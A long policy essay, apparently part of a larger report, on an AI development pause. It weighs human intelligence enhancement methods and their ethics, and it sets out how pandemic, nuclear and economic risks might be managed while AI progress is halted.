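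Governments might not have to choose between the two plans immediately. The preferred version of Plan S starts with a halt of at least three to five years, after which capabilities rise much more slowly than under Plan A. Researchers could run all these tests during the halt. Governments can relax the halt if the results favour developing better AI, but they would struggle to withdraw expert-level AI once companies had built it. The risk of starting with a halt is that the agreement might break down before better AI had done any useful research.

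The results could also be bad for both plans. If safety methods don't transfer and AI doesn't improve at conceptual work, progress would depend on human researchers, and on whether there could be more of them or smarter ones.

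## Should the time be used to raise human intelligence?

Yudkowsky and Soares hope a long pause would give time to produce researchers smart enough to solve alignment. They make the case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable, but so far beyond today's researchers that confidence in a solution is little evidence that it works, as it was for alchemists. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, mostly by thinking, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people "one or two steps" beyond him would also learn to notice their own wishful thinking.

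They prefer enhanced humans to AIs for this research because an AI clever enough to do it would already be dangerous, while modestly enhanced humans would have much the same emotions and social instincts as everyone else. The enhanced humans would only need to work out how to build a superintelligence whose design they understood.

Efforts to raise human intelligence could not outpace AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine many enhanced researchers working for years or decades after the AI companies have shut down. They find it "very uncertain" that the plan would work, and they want governments to fund other approaches as well.

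Isaac Newton is a difficult case for the theory that self-deception fades at very high levels of intelligence. He was about as gifted as anyone on record, yet he spent decades on alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that they want people more intelligent than Newton, but nobody has met such a person, so their theory is a guess about how such people would think.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use IVF can already pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence. The company reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants that large studies have linked to a trait. The parents then choose which embryo to implant, without altering its DNA.

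IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. If a score has a correlation of *r* with IQ, its predictions have a standard deviation of 15*r* across the population. Embryos from one couple differ less than strangers do. The variance of their scores is about half as large, which divides the standard deviation by √2. Choosing the highest-scoring of *n* embryos, instead of one at random, therefore gives

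expected gain = *i*(*n*) × *r* × 15/√2

where *i*(*n*) is the average value of the highest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). For ten embryos *i*(*n*) is 1.54, so a score with a correlation of 0.3 yields 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6, or about 5 points.

| Correlation of the score with IQ | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
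|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 points | 3.3 points | 5.3 points |
| 0.3 | 3.7 points | 4.9 points | 8.0 points |
| 0.44 | 5.4 points | 7.2 points | 11.7 points |
| 0.7 | 8.6 points | 11.4 points | 18.6 points |

The top row is close to a 2019 estimate in the journal *Cell* of about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten. The third row matches the claims of Nucleus Genomics, an American company. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports both. Nucleus says its score explains 19% of the variation between siblings, and √0.19 is about 0.44. The last row is roughly the ceiling for any score if the summed effects of inherited differences account for half of the variation in IQ.

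The "14 IQ points" figure Nucleus advertises is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is half as large. Even at the accuracy Nucleus claims, the score would correctly identify the smarter of two siblings only about 64% of the time. In September 2026 the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it can tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal.

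The 5-point figure is probably too high as well. Parents who carry certain variants may also live in richer areas or have more education, so a score can partly reflect those advantages rather than the child's own genes. Siblings share a home, so comparing them removes much of this bias. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* found that scores predicted IQ 48% less strongly within families than between them. If the correlation of 0.3 comes from unrelated people, a 48% cut reduces the gain from 4.9 points to about 2.5. Fletcher, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis*, note that reductions of more than 50% are typical, and warn that sibling comparisons don't cleanly isolate the direct effects of genes either.

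Many embryos also never become babies. *PEStimate*, which describes a tool for estimating the benefits of screening embryos against disease, points out that an embryo's score matters only if the embryo would lead to a birth. If only four of the ten embryos would do so, the gain drops from 4.9 points to 3.3, or to 1.7 with the sibling correction.

Other errors are harder to quantify. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains that scores work best for people who resemble those in the original studies, who have mostly been of European descent. According to *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics*, scores that work today may also predict less well for embryos, because the children will grow up in a different world from the adults whose data went into the score.

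Suppose the full 5-point gain were real and 100,000 children got it, roughly the number born through IVF in the United States each year. If IQ follows a bell curve, about 380 of them would have IQs above 145, compared with 135 otherwise. But about 4,900 of the children born in the country each year would reach that level anyway, so the programme would increase their number by only 5%. It would be quicker to recruit some of the gifted adults who now work on other things.

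A child also takes about 25 years to become a researcher. By the middle estimate given earlier, a pause has only about a one-in-four chance of lasting that long.

### Selecting again and again

Scientists could go further by repeating the selection. They would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, make new embryos and select again. Each round might take months instead of a generation.

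At a correlation of 0.3, five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add about 24 points, or 13 with the sibling correction. These estimates assume the score stays equally accurate and scientists start with enough unrelated families to avoid inbreeding. Both assumptions become less likely to hold with each round. A score often relies on a marker that sits close to the variant that matters, and each new mixing of DNA separates some of these pairs, which makes the score less accurate.

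Five rounds would also raise the score itself by more than five standard deviations. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* found that prediction was linear across the range it studied. People three standard deviations above average on the score did one to two standard deviations better than average on cognitive and educational measures as adults. Nobody knows whether the relationship stays linear up to five standard deviations.

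Supporters of repeated embryo selection cite evidence from farming. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded an embryo-testing company, cites experiments in which breeders have selected maize for oil content for more than 100 generations and are still making progress. But the breeders grew the maize and measured its oil before choosing which plants to breed from. With repeated embryo selection, nobody would find out whether the genetic score used to choose embryos had stopped tracking intelligence until the final children were old enough to test.

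The main technical obstacle is making human eggs in the lab. A team at Kyoto University bred mice from eggs made from stem cells in 2012, but no one has reported a human birth from such an egg. In 2025 researchers in Oregon put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and fertilised them. About 9% developed for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Even if the method became safe within 10 to 20 years, the first researchers born through it would start work 35 to 45 years after the pause began.

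### Editing embryos

Selection can only use the genetic variants that parents pass on, whereas editing could add helpful ones directly. Hsu argues that the human population already contains enough variants to produce someone as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person.

A simple model shows where such claims come from. Suppose 10,000 variants affect IQ equally, and that each has a helpful and an unhelpful version, both equally common. Everyone carries two copies of each. A person with only helpful versions would then be

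√(2 × 10,000) ≈ 141

standard deviations above average in the genetic part of intelligence. Long before that, something would fail, such as the brain's energy supply. The figure only shows that a shortage of genetic variation isn't what limits the method.

If genes account for half of the variation in IQ, each helpful copy in this model adds about 0.15 points, so a gain of 30 points takes about 200 correct edits. The only known children from edited embryos were born in China in 2018 and 2019. The scientist responsible, He Jiankui, targeted a single gene in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. He did not get the exact changes he wanted, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. To make hundreds of edits, scientists would also have to identify, for each one, which of several neighbouring variants affects intelligence.

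Enthusiasts are more hopeful. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A thinks that in the first generation, genetic methods could very likely raise IQ by two standard deviations (30 points), and fairly likely by three to six or more. The commenter's main worry is that each further helpful variant might add less than the one before. No experiment on people has tested any of this, and a 30-point gain in one generation would be several times the largest credible claim for choosing among embryos.

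### Changing adult brains

A method that worked on adults would avoid the 25-year wait for children to grow up. In 2023 GeneSmith and kman, two pseudonymous writers, proposed one in *Significantly enhancing adult intelligence with gene editing may be possible*. Their method would send gene-editing molecules into the brain to change many genetic variants in a large share of its cells.

One of the two has since changed his or her mind. Commenting on Plan A, kman called the essay "very overly optimistic" and doubted that the idea could work without big breakthroughs in both editing and delivery. kman still wants a huge project to attempt them, but now considers changes to embryos much easier and quite likely to work within a couple of decades. (Both writers have a stake in the field. kman is starting an organisation to plan research on adult enhancement, and GeneSmith runs a start-up that works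 on making many edits at once.)

Timing may be a harder problem than delivery. As a child grows up, the brain prunes long-range connections and fixes many others in place. If a variant raises IQ by changing how the brain develops, adding it at age 30 could be too late.

Brain-computer interfaces do not involve genetics. Electrodes record or stimulate neurons, and a computer translates the signals. Paralysed patients have used them to move cursors and to speak through a synthetic voice, but no trial has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent. *We have to Upgrade*, which urges AI safety researchers to work on these devices, guesses that a real upgrade is about 15 years away. One reader put the chance of that at "essentially zero", because even a method that already worked in chimpanzees might need 15 years of adaptation, ethical review and testing. Another reader, who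 had begun a neuroscience doctorate to work on enhancement, came to think that large gains were 50 to 75 years away, partly because academia makes it hard to do research aimed at improving healthy people.

It is also unclear what an implant would add. People can already express most of their thoughts to a computer in words, and a faster connection wouldn't make them think faster. One commenter lists more ambitious ideas, such as linking several brains or connecting one to lab-grown neural tissue, but doesn't expect much from them. Someone else suggested that interfaces might have a use unrelated to intelligence, which is to let American and Chinese leaders verify that they are telling each other the truth about an AI treaty.

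Surgeons could also try transplanting extra brain tissue. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* who spent years on this research warns that new neurons can connect wrongly, and that this is worse than having too few.

### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole-brain emulation would reproduce a particular person's mind as software. Scientists would scan a brain finely enough to record its neurons and their connections, work out how each neuron responds to its inputs, and run the result on a computer. Running the software at 100 times human speed, or making 1,000 copies of one good researcher, might be enough even if the emulated person were no cleverer than the original.

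In 2024 scientists published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Biologists mapped the wiring of a tiny worm's 302 neurons in 1986 but still can't reproduce all of its behaviour from the map. This supports a Plan A commenter's view that the wiring is not the main obstacle, because scientists also need to capture what the neurons do.

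During a pause, partial success at brain emulation could be worse than failure, because someone who learned how the cortex processes information might use the principles to build a new kind of AI long before anyone could emulate a person. Regulators would therefore have to treat much of the research on emulation as AI research. If emulation did succeed, emulated people might offer a way out of the pause.

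These are the prospects for the methods as they stand in late 2026. The lead times are rough guesses, and they assume that work starts on the day the pause does:

| Method | What exists now | Plausible gain | Years until enhanced people do research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Companies sell it | 2–5 points | About 26 |
| Repeated selection | Mice from lab-grown eggs | 13–24 points after five rounds, if scores stay accurate | 35–45 |
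| Editing embryos | Children with one edited gene | Unknown; supporters expect 30 points or more | 35–45 |
| Editing adults | No human trials for intelligence | Unknown, possibly none | Unknown |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Implants for paralysed patients | None shown so far | Unknown |
| Whole-brain emulation | A wiring map of a fly's brain | Speed and copies, with no rise in IQ needed | Unknown, probably decades |

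The only method available today is far too weak for what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, and the methods that might be strong enough would need a pause of about 40 years. There is still reason to start the laboratory work early, because it has to come first and costs little. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to spend only $2–4 million on human enhancement in 2026, according to *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), while Nucleus alone has raised about $32 million.

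### The argument under the Plan A announcement

When the AI Futures Project published its scenario in 2026, a reader asked why Plan S, the outline of a near-total halt, didn't mention enhancement. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* names six people who wrote the scenario, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. The one who outlined Plan S replied that enhancement was only one way to prepare the world for superintelligence, and not an especially important one, and that others included better public reasoning, reliable lie detectors and a burden of proof on AI developers. The author had also hesitated to raise a subject that makes many people angry.

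The reader considered enhancement much more powerful than any of these. If everyone's IQ were 45 points lower, people might build superintelligence without noticing the danger, so a world 45 points cleverer would probably have options that nobody can think of today. As the reader understood it, Plan A was recommended partly because it was unclear what people would do with the extra decades of Plan S, and the reader offered enhancement as the answer. The reader also compared humanity's current state to being drunk or tired, when nobody should make an important, irreversible decision.

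The author then realised that the two of them had been discussing different things. The author had pictured a small number of "super genius kids", while the reader wanted to raise the intelligence of most people. That would require governments to impose enhancement or most parents to lose their distaste for it, which might not happen until the first enhanced children had grown up. The author thought it could happen in "40ish years" at the earliest and was very unlikely even after 60, including if a ban on AI held for a century.

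Demography supports the author. Even if every baby born from tomorrow were enhanced, enhanced people would not make up half of all adults for about 45 years, assuming people lived to 73. The first would turn 18 in 18 years, and reaching half would take about 27 more.

Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal doesn't require enhancing everyone, because a few thousand exceptional researchers might be enough to solve alignment. But enhancing so few people would lose most of the benefit the reader hoped for, since everyone else would be no wiser about when to restart AI.

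The two also disagreed about what the enhanced children would do. The author pointed out that many people racing to build superintelligence at OpenAI and Anthropic have very high IQs, and asked what would happen if the children joined them and sped up the race. The reader saw no reason for most of the children to want to race, and expected the majority to stop the rest.

The number of clever people at AI companies is weak evidence that intelligence affects anyone's wish to race, because these companies hire clever people and would be full of them either way. But the majority the reader describes might not be much protection either. If 1,000 people beyond Einstein's level grew up during a pause and 1% of them joined a secret project, those ten might be enough to find an algorithm that makes the compute cap useless while the other 990 were still working on alignment.

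Yudkowsky and Soares would reduce this danger by starting with people who are visibly altruistic, raising their intelligence slowly, and having them work in well-designed institutions. They accept that worries about a power grab are reasonable. A critic of *New cause area human intelligence amplification* would go further and fund research into moral enhancement, arguing that very intelligent people would still have tribal loyalties and biases. The same critic would rather build an aligned AI first and let it develop enhancement safely. But people who want enhancement because they think today's researchers can't build an aligned AI would have no reason to accept that order.

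### Ethical objections

The first person at risk is the child, who can't consent. In December 2025, committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic embryo screening. *Foretelling the Future* notes that most of the data on it come from models instead of births. Selecting for one trait can also change others that share genes with it, so parents who choose an embryo for its high IQ score may unknowingly accept a higher risk of something else.

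Supporters reply that any of the embryos might have been born anyway, and that the chosen child could not have existed with different genes. This is a fairly good answer for a single round of selection, which also has small effects. *Non-invasive prenatal testing for 'non-medical' traits* describes a missing piece of DNA that lowers IQ by 4.3 points on average, about as much as selection might add, and says doctors would consider that loss too small to count as a disorder.

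The answer doesn't apply to repeated selection or editing, which would produce combinations of genes that no one has ever had. These are also the only genetic methods that might produce the people Yudkowsky and Soares want. A cautious programme would start with a few children and check that they grew into healthy adults before creating thousands more. It would take 60 years, with 15 for laboratory work, 20 for observing the first children and 25 for the second group to grow up. A faster programme would put the children at greater risk.

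Cost is another problem. In CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, one patient said she had spent about $10,000 on screening, and IVF itself usually costs more. tsvibt, a blogger who advocates changing the genes of future children, expects prices to fall after a decade or two, as they did for cars and phones. Even if they do, the first enhanced children would reach senior positions before those born 20 years later had finished school, and might advise governments on how to restart AI. Lower prices also wouldn't help families whose ancestry makes the scores less accurate. Governments could subsidise access from the start and pay for genetic studies in more populations, though better studies would take years.

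Parents could be coerced into selecting embryos for intelligence even without a law. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* reports that Genomic Prediction, the company Hsu co-founded, screened out embryos with very low predicted IQs but would not select for high ones. Hsu expected the public to demand selection for high IQ and another company to provide it. Nucleus now sells it, and Herasight, covered in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026), also screens for IQ. If such tests became common and were thought to work, parents who disliked the idea might use them so that their children could compete.

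A government that believed humanity's survival depended on enhanced researchers would have a much stronger motive to interfere. It might pay people to have certain children, or press those children into alignment research even if they would rather be musicians. At a minimum, parents and children would need a firm right to refuse.

Governments have tried before to control who has children. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, often after labelling them "feeble-minded", and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. Defenders of embryo selection say that eugenics was wrong because the state forced it on people, while parents today choose for themselves. That argument is a reasonable defence of a private clinic, but it's much less convincing for a national programme that aims to breed cleverer citizens for a public purpose, even if everyone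 in it volunteers.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people stop AI first and argue afterwards about whether to ban intelligence enhancement or subsidise it. Drafters of a pause treaty could follow that advice and leave enhancement out. A country might then start a large enhancement programme and alarm its rivals, but they would have a couple of decades to respond before the enhanced children grew up.

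## How should the world handle its other dangers without advanced AI?

A pause would leave people exposed for longer to nuclear weapons, pandemics and the other dangers of the modern world. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which add up for as long as some condition lasts, from step risks, which come from a single transition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. It describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

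A pause delays the transition to advanced AI, but that makes the transition safer only if people use the time to prepare. It also prolongs state risks, which build up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. Each extra year with nuclear weapons, for example, adds some risk whatever people do about AI. A freeze would create another state risk, because criminals and terrorists would have today's AI models for decades.

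### How much risk the wait adds

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. If a danger has a chance *p* over a century and the yearly risk stays constant, its chance over 30 years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^0.3

| Danger | Ord's estimate for 100 years | Over 30 years |
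|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1.0% |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 | 1.0% |
| Other dangers of human origin, such as a permanent tyranny | 1 in 50 | 0.6% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.003% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 | 0.003% |
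| All of these together | About 9% | 2.7% |

The total is about 0.09% a year, close to the 0.1% that Carlsmith used for illustration. Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at 10%. Suppose superintelligence would end the other dangers if it went well. A 30-year pause would then improve humanity's chances only if it cut AI risk from 10% to below about 7.5%. If AI is more dangerous than Ord estimated, a smaller proportional cut would be enough.

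Ord reassessed these risks in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024. He thinks the risk from climate change has fallen, because the world is no longer heading for the worst emissions scenarios and scientists now consider extreme sensitivity to carbon dioxide less likely. He thinks the nuclear risk has risen and the picture for pandemics is mixed. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed by that much. In a later podcast, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he still put the chance of catastrophe this century, including from AI, at about one in six.

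Ord's figure for engineered pandemics has drawn the most criticism. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, argues that Ord gives far too little evidence for it. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) gave a 0.01% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert said 1%. Ord's estimate is more than 300 times the superforecasters', though he counts some catastrophes that fall short of extinction. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are meant only to show "the right order of magnitude", but the gap is so wide that his pandemic figure may not meet even that standard.

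If the critics are right, waiting is safer than the table suggests, which strengthens the case for a pause. Bostrom also judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk. *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of his book, raises the "Great Filter" as a counterargument. Astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, perhaps because something usually destroys them. Runaway AI is an unlikely explanation, because it might spread through space and be visible. This is a weak reason to take other dangers more seriously, since intelligent life may simply be rare.

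The assumption that risk stays constant probably matters more, because biotechnology will keep getting cheaper during a pause. If the yearly risk from engineered pandemics started at Ord's average and doubled every ten years, the total risk over 30 years would be 3.4% instead of 1%.

### Defending against pandemics

Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but Ord worries that as biology gets easier, more people will be able to cause one, raising the chance that one of them wants to. AI may already be speeding this up by explaining techniques that once took years to learn. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, experts still disagree about how much to worry because nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled attack on the scale they fear. A freeze would deny attackers better models, but it could not recall those already downloaded.

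To carry out a biological attack, a group has to succeed at every stage of what *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls the "biorisk chain". If there are five stages and the group has a 50% chance at each, its overall chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If AI raises the chance at one stage to 90%, the overall chance is still under 6%, but if it raises all five to 80%, the overall chance is about 33%. Governments should therefore guard the physical stages, where AI's advice helps least. The cheapest first step is probably to require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and screen each order for dangerous sequences.

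Some attacks, natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents would still occur. Ord is most enthusiastic about sequencing and clean air because they work against unknown pathogens, require little of the public, reduce ordinary illness, and are useless to attackers.

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find a virus that nobody was looking for. Laboratories could run it on sewage or on air from airports, and look for an unfamiliar sequence that grows exponentially. Suppose that when 1% of a city has caught a new virus in the past week, one in ten million fragments in the sewage comes from that virus. A sample of a billion fragments, which costs very roughly $1,000 to read, would contain about 100 of them. Reading ten times as many fragments would detect the virus when a tenth as many people had it, which is only about ten days earlier if infections triple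 every five days. For a virus that spreads silently for years, as HIV did, it could be far earlier.

The best evidence so far comes from a simpler method, testing arriving air travellers for a known virus. In late 2021 an American programme that did this found one variant of Covid about six weeks before any other laboratory in North America reported it. Detection is much easier when the virus is already known.

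**Protective equipment.** If a pandemic were deadly enough, people who run power stations and water systems might refuse to go to work. A reusable rubber respirator costs about $30 and lasts for years. American safety rules assume that a properly fitted one cuts the wearer's exposure to airborne contaminants at least tenfold. In early 2020 the US stockpile held about 12 million disposable N95 respirators, but officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year.

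Protective equipment works only if people wear it. In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, a campaign raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, and surgical masks reduced confirmed symptomatic Covid by about 11%. Workers who had trained with good respirators and feared for their lives would presumably do much better.

**Cleaner air.** Ord was struck by how rarely people caught Covid on planes, even near an infected passenger, and credits the planes' air filters. In a room with steady conditions, the concentration of virus in the air is inversely proportional to its removal rate. If ventilation and natural decay give a classroom the equivalent of two air changes an hour, and two portable filters add five more, the concentration falls by about 70%, to 2/7 of its original level.

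Results outside the laboratory are less consistent. An Italian study of more than 10,000 classrooms found far fewer Covid infections where ventilation was good, but schools with good ventilation may differ in other ways. A small randomised trial of filters in Australian care homes found no clear reduction in respiratory infections overall. The filters were in bedrooms, but residents also met in shared rooms.

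Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC), at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, kills germs but barely penetrates the outer layer of dead skin, whereas ordinary germicidal lamps damage skin and eyes. In a room where staff cleaned mouse cages, it removed more than 99% of an airborne virus. It is much less certain that far-UVC prevents many infections among people. Researchers still need to study the effects of decades of exposure and of the ozone that the lamps produce, and a pause would give them time to do so.

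**Vaccines.** Companies developed several Covid vaccines within a year, faster than the two years or more that experts had expected. (The mumps vaccine of the 1960s took about four years, though Ord puts the previous record at ten.) Governments and health organisations now aim to have a vaccine within 100 days, mainly by testing vaccines against each family of viruses in advance. Researchers estimate that a Covid vaccine in 100 days could have saved about 8 million lives.

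Even a vaccine that is ready in 100 days would come too late without the other measures. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and each round of infection takes five days. Starting from one case, the twentieth round, at day 100, has 3²⁰ cases, or about 3.5 billion. Now suppose two-thirds of infections happen in shared buildings, and cleaner air prevents 70% of those. Each person then infects 1.6 others, and the twentieth round has 1.6²⁰ cases, or about 12,000. The outbreak is still growing, but most people have not been infected when the vaccine is ready.

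These are rough costs and lead times for a programme in the United States:

| Measure | Cost | Time until widely useful |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | About $11 million a year to read a billion fragments daily at 30 sites, plus staff and sampling | 1–3 years |
| Respirators | About $1.5 billion for 50 million essential workers | 1–3 years |
| Air filters | About $1.5 billion for two $250 machines in each of 3 million classrooms, plus electricity and new filters | 1–3 years; decades to improve most buildings |
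| Far-UVC | $500 or more per lamp, with several in a large room | 3–10 years |
| Vaccines in 100 days | Billions of dollars a year | 5–10 years |

Most of this is cheap compared with Covid, which cost the world trillions of dollars. But 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* reports that work on the worst biological disasters gets only a small part of health-security funding. Many people in biosecurity had expected governments to rush to act after Covid and then lose interest, but according to Ord, the initial rush never happened. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled almost $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind two of the fastest Covid vaccines. A treaty that stops AI for decades could commit its members to a minimum budget for pandemic defence, since they would be choosing to live with the danger of pandemics for longer.

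### Nuclear weapons after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year, though Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Both countries could load stored warheads onto existing missiles much faster than they could build new missiles.

Two years before the treaty expired, Ord thought the world's nuclear stockpiles, which had been falling since 1986, would most likely start to rise. He had kept his estimate of nuclear risk low partly because scientists know of no clear way for a war with existing arsenals to cause human extinction. That reason would be weaker if arsenals grew much larger.

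The chance of any nuclear war matters to the parties to a pause, as well as the chance of extinction. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, it would be 26% over 30 years. A nuclear war that humanity survived would probably still end the pause, because governments at war would not let each other's inspectors into their data centres. The survivors might then race to build AI with little thought for safety.

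Washington and Moscow could promise to stay below the old limits and resume exchanging data on their forces, neither of which would require a new treaty. Bringing in China would be harder, because it has about 600 warheads, far fewer than either of the others, and argues that they should cut first. Inspections of AI chips might get American and Chinese officials used to working together, but the two countries should keep any nuclear agreement legally separate from the pause, so that a dispute over one doesn't end both.

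The experts who would design these agreements have been leaving the field. According to Ord, the MacArthur Foundation supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction before it withdrew. Philanthropists spent only tens of millions of dollars a year on this work, so a single large donor could replace the lost funding.

### An economy without the AI boom

Investors have paid for AI growth that a freeze would prevent. Early in 2026, Jensen (*How We're Processing AI's More Dangerous Phase*) expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest $650 billion that year, up from $410 billion in 2025. The companies have since raised their planned spending. Bivens (*An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*) doubts that AI spending alone kept the United States out of recession in 2025, when the economy grew by 2.2%.

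As a rough calculation of the shock, suppose the four companies cut investment by $400 billion, half of which would have gone on imports. American output would fall by $200 billion, or about 0.6%. If shares also fell by $10 trillion and households spent three cents less a year for each dollar they lost, output would fall by another 1%. Together, these losses would bring growth of 2% almost to a stop. The damage could be much worse if the companies had borrowed heavily and their lenders got into trouble too.

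Bostrom worries that a recession would make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. A pause could cause one even though the economy managed well before AI, because companies and investors have since spent trillions of dollars expecting more of it. A recession in the first year could also help elect politicians who had promised to end the pause. Governments could soften the shock by announcing the limits in stages and buying some of the unwanted chips. AI companies would also keep earning money from existing models, so their growth would stop before their revenue did.

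Slower problems, such as low birth rates, would last longer. Women in most rich countries have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children each needed to keep a population stable. At 1.4 children per woman, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before. Nearly everyone who will work in the next 20 years is already alive, so even a successful policy to raise birth rates would do little for the economy during most of a 30-year pause. Immigration helps the countries that receive it, and better health in old age would let people everywhere work longer if they wished.

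Fewer workers also means fewer researchers, and each researcher is achieving less. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that American research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate it would fall to a fifth of its present level in 30 years, and the country would need five times as many researchers to keep growing at the same pace. Many people had expected AI to do the work of those extra researchers. If growth in income per person fell from 2% to 1% a year, after 30 years people would be about 26% poorer than if it had stayed at 2%.

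Existing AI could make up some of the difference, as Kokotajlo expects. Governments could do more by removing delays that have nothing to do with intelligence. Many medical trials, for example, spend years recruiting patients. In 2020 British doctors enrolled Covid patients at ordinary hospitals in a trial called RECOVERY, and within about 100 days they had shown that a cheap steroid cut deaths among patients on ventilators by a third. Permanent trial networks of this kind could test treatments for common diseases, which would also mean fewer people die waiting for better medicine from AI.

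If chip production stopped, governments could connect the power plants built for data centres to homes and factories. When they restrict something, they should also check what people will use instead. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* describes how campaigners delayed nuclear power without reducing demand for electricity, so countries burned more coal.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that safety may deserve more weight than faster growth in science policy. It adds that this need not mean slowing science, only directing more effort to other goals. This fits with differential technological development, which prioritizes protective technologies.

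### Could slower growth be more dangerous?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, offer an economic argument that slowing technology usually makes a catastrophe more likely. In their basic model, each level of technology carries some yearly risk, and

total risk = the sum, over all technology levels, of yearly risk × years spent at that level

The chance of survival is e^(−total risk). If the world moves through a dangerous level of technology twice as fast, it takes on half the risk there. If technology stops forever at a level with any risk, the total risk grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain.

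Faster growth helps only if the world is heading somewhere safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it may be, because rich people gain little from consuming more and have a lot to lose by dying. In their main version,

yearly risk = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β

where *A* is the level of technology, *k* is a constant, and *x* is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself. The rest goes on safety, including the cost of not using dangerous inventions. They assume that β is greater than α, so a society that put all its further growth into safety would become safer. At first people are too poor to sacrifice much and the risk rises with technology, but later they spend enough to bring it down. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after a similar theory about inequality. The value of extra consumption has to fall quickly enough as people get richer, or the risk never drops fast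 enough for long-term survival.

In their example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that existential risk is 0.1% a year today and rises for about 25 years before it falls. Humanity's chance of survival is then about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

We can use the same numbers to estimate how a pause would affect the world's chance of survival. Suppose stopping AI slowed the growth of all other technology from 2% a year to 1.5% for 30 years. The world would end up 7.5 years behind, and its chance of survival would fall by about 0.6 percentage points. A pause that raised the chance of a safe AI transition from 90% to 91% would more than make up for that.

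2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, drew a much stronger conclusion from a later version of the paper, that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". In the model, this holds only if the freeze never ends. The result also depends on the slowdown affecting every technology equally and on danger coming from having a technology, so it is an argument about state risks. An AI pause would stop only one technology, and vaccine development could continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves note that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the pace of all technology.

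They also consider step risks, which come from developing something new. If each invention carries a fixed risk however quickly it arrives, speed makes no difference, and the safest course is never to develop the dangerous ones. In their revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) combine the two kinds of risk and find that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high. That is a good argument against letting the whole economy stagnate during a pause, but it doesn't help much in deciding how long to wait before building superintelligence.

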